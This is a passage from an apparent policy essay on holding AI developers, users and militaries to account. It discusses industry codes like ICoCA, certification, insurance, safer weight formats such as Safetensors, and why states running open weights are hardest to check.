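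Even so, the association did not punish the guards from Nisour Square. The United States prosecuted four of them. A jury convicted them in 2014, and President Trump pardoned them in 2020.

A similar association for military AI suppliers could set rules for testing, record-keeping and reporting failures. Defence ministries could refuse to buy from companies outside it, much as they already impose technical requirements through procurement. However, ICoCA checks contractors, and the states that hire them usually want disciplined guards. Military AI is used by the state itself, so the code would have to be enforced by the party whose conduct most needs checking. The Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic suggests what can happen when a supplier's rules are stricter than the buyer wants.

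### Whom can these methods reach?

Companies that care about their reputation are the easiest to influence. A certificate can help them win customers, insurers can reward precautions, and bad publicity can drive customers away. Publicity alone was enough to make Cursor credit Kimi. But these companies already do the most to follow release norms, so decentralised checks improve their behaviour but don't affect developers who ignore the norms.

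For careless users, safer tools are more promising than judging users afterwards. Hugging Face's Safetensors, for example, is a file format for weights that does not let a downloaded model file run hidden code. It protects people who have never thought about the danger, without anyone having to identify them. Hubs and hosting services can build in similar protections. A careless company may also change its habits if its insurer insists, but a hobbyist with no insurance policy and no customers will not face that pressure.

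Determined criminals won't apply for a certificate or buy liability insurance, and they can choose a model with no safeguards. Shared defence is the only one of these methods that directly affects them, because it makes their attacks more likely to fail. That reduces harm, but it doesn't hold anyone to account. Identifying, arresting and punishing an attacker still takes police and courts, often in more than one country.

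States are the hardest to reach. Buterin thinks militaries are the most likely source of an AI catastrophe, and expects governments to exempt their armed forces and the companies that work closely with them from safety rules. He also accepts that liability doesn't solve this. Journalists, employees and campaign groups can embarrass a democratic government and give a court or parliament the evidence to act, but they cannot open a classified log or compel a general to testify. When an armed force runs open weights on its own network, there is no supplier whose staff could refuse or whose documents could leak, so outsiders lose the route that worked against Unit 8200.
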